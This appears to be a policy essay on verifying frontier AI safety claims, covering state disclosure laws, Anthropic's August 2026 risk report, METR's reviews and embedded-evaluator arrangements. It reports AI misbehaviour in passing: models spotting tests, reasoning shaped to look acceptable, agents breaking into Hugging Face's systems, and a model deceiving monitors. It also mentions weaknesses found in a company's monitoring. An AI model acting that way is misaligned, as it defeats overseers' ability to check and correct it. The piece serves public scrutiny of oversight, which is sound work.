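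The American summaries of internal use cover the months when only the developer's staff have access to the model. In New York, a large developer must file within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review, so the summary for January to March 2027 will be due by 30 April. A company could therefore use a new model internally from early January for nearly four months before DIGIT reads about it. The public will not see the summary, and California exempts its own summaries from public records requests.

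Illinois's law, SB 315, requires independent audits from 2027. California and New York require large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but do not require them to have an audit. The obvious standard for an auditor to use is the developer's own safety framework, but a company can pass such an audit by making modest commitments and meeting them.

New York's penalties create a similar incentive. The Attorney General can seek them if a large developer fails to follow its own framework, which gives published promises legal force but also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised Anthropic for writing a "frontier compliance framework" that was weaker than its main safety policy and had no binding provisions on internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the commentator thezvi, reports that Anthropic's chief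 executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is reasonable while the science is changing, but an auditor can check little against a promise that the company can change at will.

### Anthropic's report of August 2026

Anthropic's main policy goes further than the state laws because it provides for a public risk report every three to six months. Each report covers threat scenarios, evidence, safeguards and a review of past decisions. The company committed only to "work towards a practice of" seeking outside review, as thezvi noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

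The second report, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report describes the situation as of 15 July, when Anthropic used its most capable model, called Model 2, only internally, so testing tied to a product launch would not have covered that model.

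Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research "low", though its best task-based tests had become saturated. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also viewed its earlier position on known chemical and biological weapons less favourably because it had discovered a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months. During that time, it relied on a safeguard that did not work as it believed. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but the case also shows that a developer can assess its own systems honestly and still be wrong about them.

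*Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, discusses other lapses that affected the evidence on misalignment, including agents that ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources, and a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had also put grading pressure on models' written reasoning. A model graded higher for acceptable-looking reasoning may learn to write it regardless of what it intends, which makes the reasoning less useful for detecting bad intentions.

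### What METR accepted and what it did not

The outside reviewer was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It had already reviewed Anthropic's risk claims three times. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low, and METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low. In May 2026, however, METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported its claim that automated research posed very low catastrophic risk.

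On 20 October 2026, METR published its review of the misalignment section of the August report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because METR thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to alignment training and safeguards. It also questioned the report's methodology, as thezvi noted.

The evidence about a model's goals comes largely from watching how it behaves in tests. Kumari reported in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic conceded that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and that this weakens the evidence.

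The public version of the report left out certain examples, and after seeing them METR thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In March, a METR employee had already spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold the examples, since details of a monitor's failures could help someone evade it, but without them a member of the public who read all 186 pages would have trusted the monitoring more than METR did.

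That left limited capability as the main reason to call the risk "low". METR could draw on its own measurements as well as Anthropic's, because it has tested models since 2023 and estimates how long a task each one can complete. Capability is the easiest of the three factors to measure and the one that developers are working to increase.

METR published this verdict 97 days after the date the assessment described, by which time Anthropic had released newer models. On 5 November METR published a second review, of the section on automated research, after about 11 weeks of analysing internal data and interviewing employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. If the October conclusion depends on models being too weak to do great harm,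 it will probably not hold for long at that rate of improvement.

For this second review, METR read both the public and private versions of the August report. It judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic then redacted parts of METR's review. The redacted parts included some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk, thezvi reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

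Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports McCandlish's explanation that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. The argument is plausible, but the same facts matter to competitors and to people judging the danger, so a company that hides them from competitors will often make the danger harder to judge. A government office, unlike a newspaper or a university, could read the full version without publishing it.

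### The terms on which evaluators enter

METR wrote these reviews before its newest arrangement with Anthropic had produced anything. Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for weeks or months. The most detailed published terms cover METR at Anthropic and Apollo Research, another safety evaluator, at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
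|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Code, data, training results and model versions needed for four agreed claims |
| Kept back | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Material that OpenAI considers infeasible or unsafe to share, or proprietary |
| Employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
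| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can dispute a redaction publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |
| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Two reports with independent conclusions |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic offers outside evaluators, with METR alone in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier with a review of the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. A favourable review from this tier deserves less trust than one from METR, because Anthropic could have blocked publication of an unfavourable one.

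OpenAI's terms are narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but the agreements of 16 November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire limit each group to a particular subject. METR will first look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests, and cannot make public its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers understand what happens inside their models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says this looks much like contract work. None of the four groups has been assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies.

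Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The public would then know that evidence was missing but not what it was. OpenAI has agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, though OpenAI decides whether a fact is confidential.

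An evaluator can partly make up for missing documents by talking to employees, who may mention problems the evaluator did not know to ask about. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. This is a fair defence of a pilot, but it does not justify describing the pilot as what Altman promised.

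OpenAI can also request delays to publication. Even a short delay can matter a great deal, because a finding about a frontier model may appear only after its successor has replaced it. METR had asked developers in October to allow timely publication and private interviews with staff.

### Whether dependence on access spoils independence

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared METR's role to that of bank examiners, whom regulators place permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is apt in one respect. An assessor working inside a company sees drafts, hears about problems early and can ask follow-up questions when an answer is odd, while an outsider who only receives documents can do little of this.

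METR is in Anthropic's offices by invitation, whereas a bank examiner works for the state, and a bank that refuses to open its books breaks the law. If an examiner finds a serious weakness, the regulator can order the bank to correct it, but METR can only publish its findings. Bank examiners' reports are normally confidential, though, so METR may tell the public more than an examiner would.

Another weakness is the small number of evaluators. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and that large banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure behind them. If 20 of 100,000 internal records showed serious misbehaviour and the evaluators had time to read 2,000 at random, they would have about a one in three chance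 of seeing even one of the 20. They could have AI agents read the rest, but the agents would make errors too. Outside investigators used AI agents in this way in the summer of 2026, after agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One investigator said in a post quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the investigators' agents often produced analysis that was wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

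Money matters less in these risk assessments than one might expect. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. However, a developer can stop giving access. Banks pay fees to some of the agencies that examine them, but this is tolerable because a bank cannot stop paying when it dislikes a report.

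The Hugging Face investigation is direct evidence that this affects what evaluators write. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but eventually spent six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting.

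METR's reviews of Anthropic, however, are evidence that evaluators don't always write what the developer wants. METR rejected the company's reasoning in May, criticised it again in October and found in November that a public report understated the facts, all while it had access or was negotiating for more. But METR is well known and well funded, and Anthropic would face public criticism for ending its access. A small firm that sells evaluations has more to lose from writing a harsh report and less protection if it does, and outsiders can't see the criticisms it leaves out.

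Evaluators also bargain over these terms from a weak position. As recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to people cited in a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and the terms it gave METR ten days later were much better. Other measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at the same time. The second measure would protect trade secrets but prevent the same people from comparing two companies' practices.

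Employees also need protection if they are to speak freely to assessors. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make remaining employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

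An evaluator that depends on a developer for access can be honest and useful without being as independent as a regulator. Its criticisms are strong evidence, more so than its reassurances, because it has reasons to soften them. More than 200 researchers signed a letter in September asking for broad access, control over findings and protection from retaliation. A developer could grant all of that and still choose which evaluator to admit. Evaluators would stop depending on developers only if they had a legal right of access and someone other than the developer chose them.

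### What California can verify

SB 53 gives the state part of this task. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a response to the dilemma that acting early can lock in bad policies, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. Under the law, companies are trusted to design their own safeguards and publish the evidence, and public bodies are responsible for verifying it. The companies' disclosures are also meant to inform better laws later.

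Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They leave several basic questions open, including how detailed a safety framework should be and how officials should rank incident reports by importance. It is hard to check a company's conduct against a short framework, but a very detailed one goes out of date and may reveal how to defeat the safeguards. If officials receive reports of every minor malfunction, they may take longer to reach a report that a model deceived its monitors.

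The Office of Emergency Services receives the companies' summaries but cannot verify them just by reading them. To check a rating of "low", an official needs to know which of the three factors supports it and whether the developer's unpublished examples are evidence against it. METR needed experienced researchers and weeks of access to find this out for one company.

Such people are scarce, and they move between the companies, the evaluators and the state. One contributor to the Carnegie report has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. A third contributor works at Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors. Nothing suggests that these ties distorted the report, and an office that hired only people without them would have few candidates. But officials, evaluators and company employees will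 often be former colleagues.

A state, however, has powers that invited evaluators lack. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the week it announced its assessors, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested that number, but a judge in a lawsuit can order a company to hand over documents, and the company does not choose which of its employees give evidence.

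New York requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years. If a model that its developer had rated low-risk caused serious harm, investigators could use these versions to see what the developer knew but did not publish.
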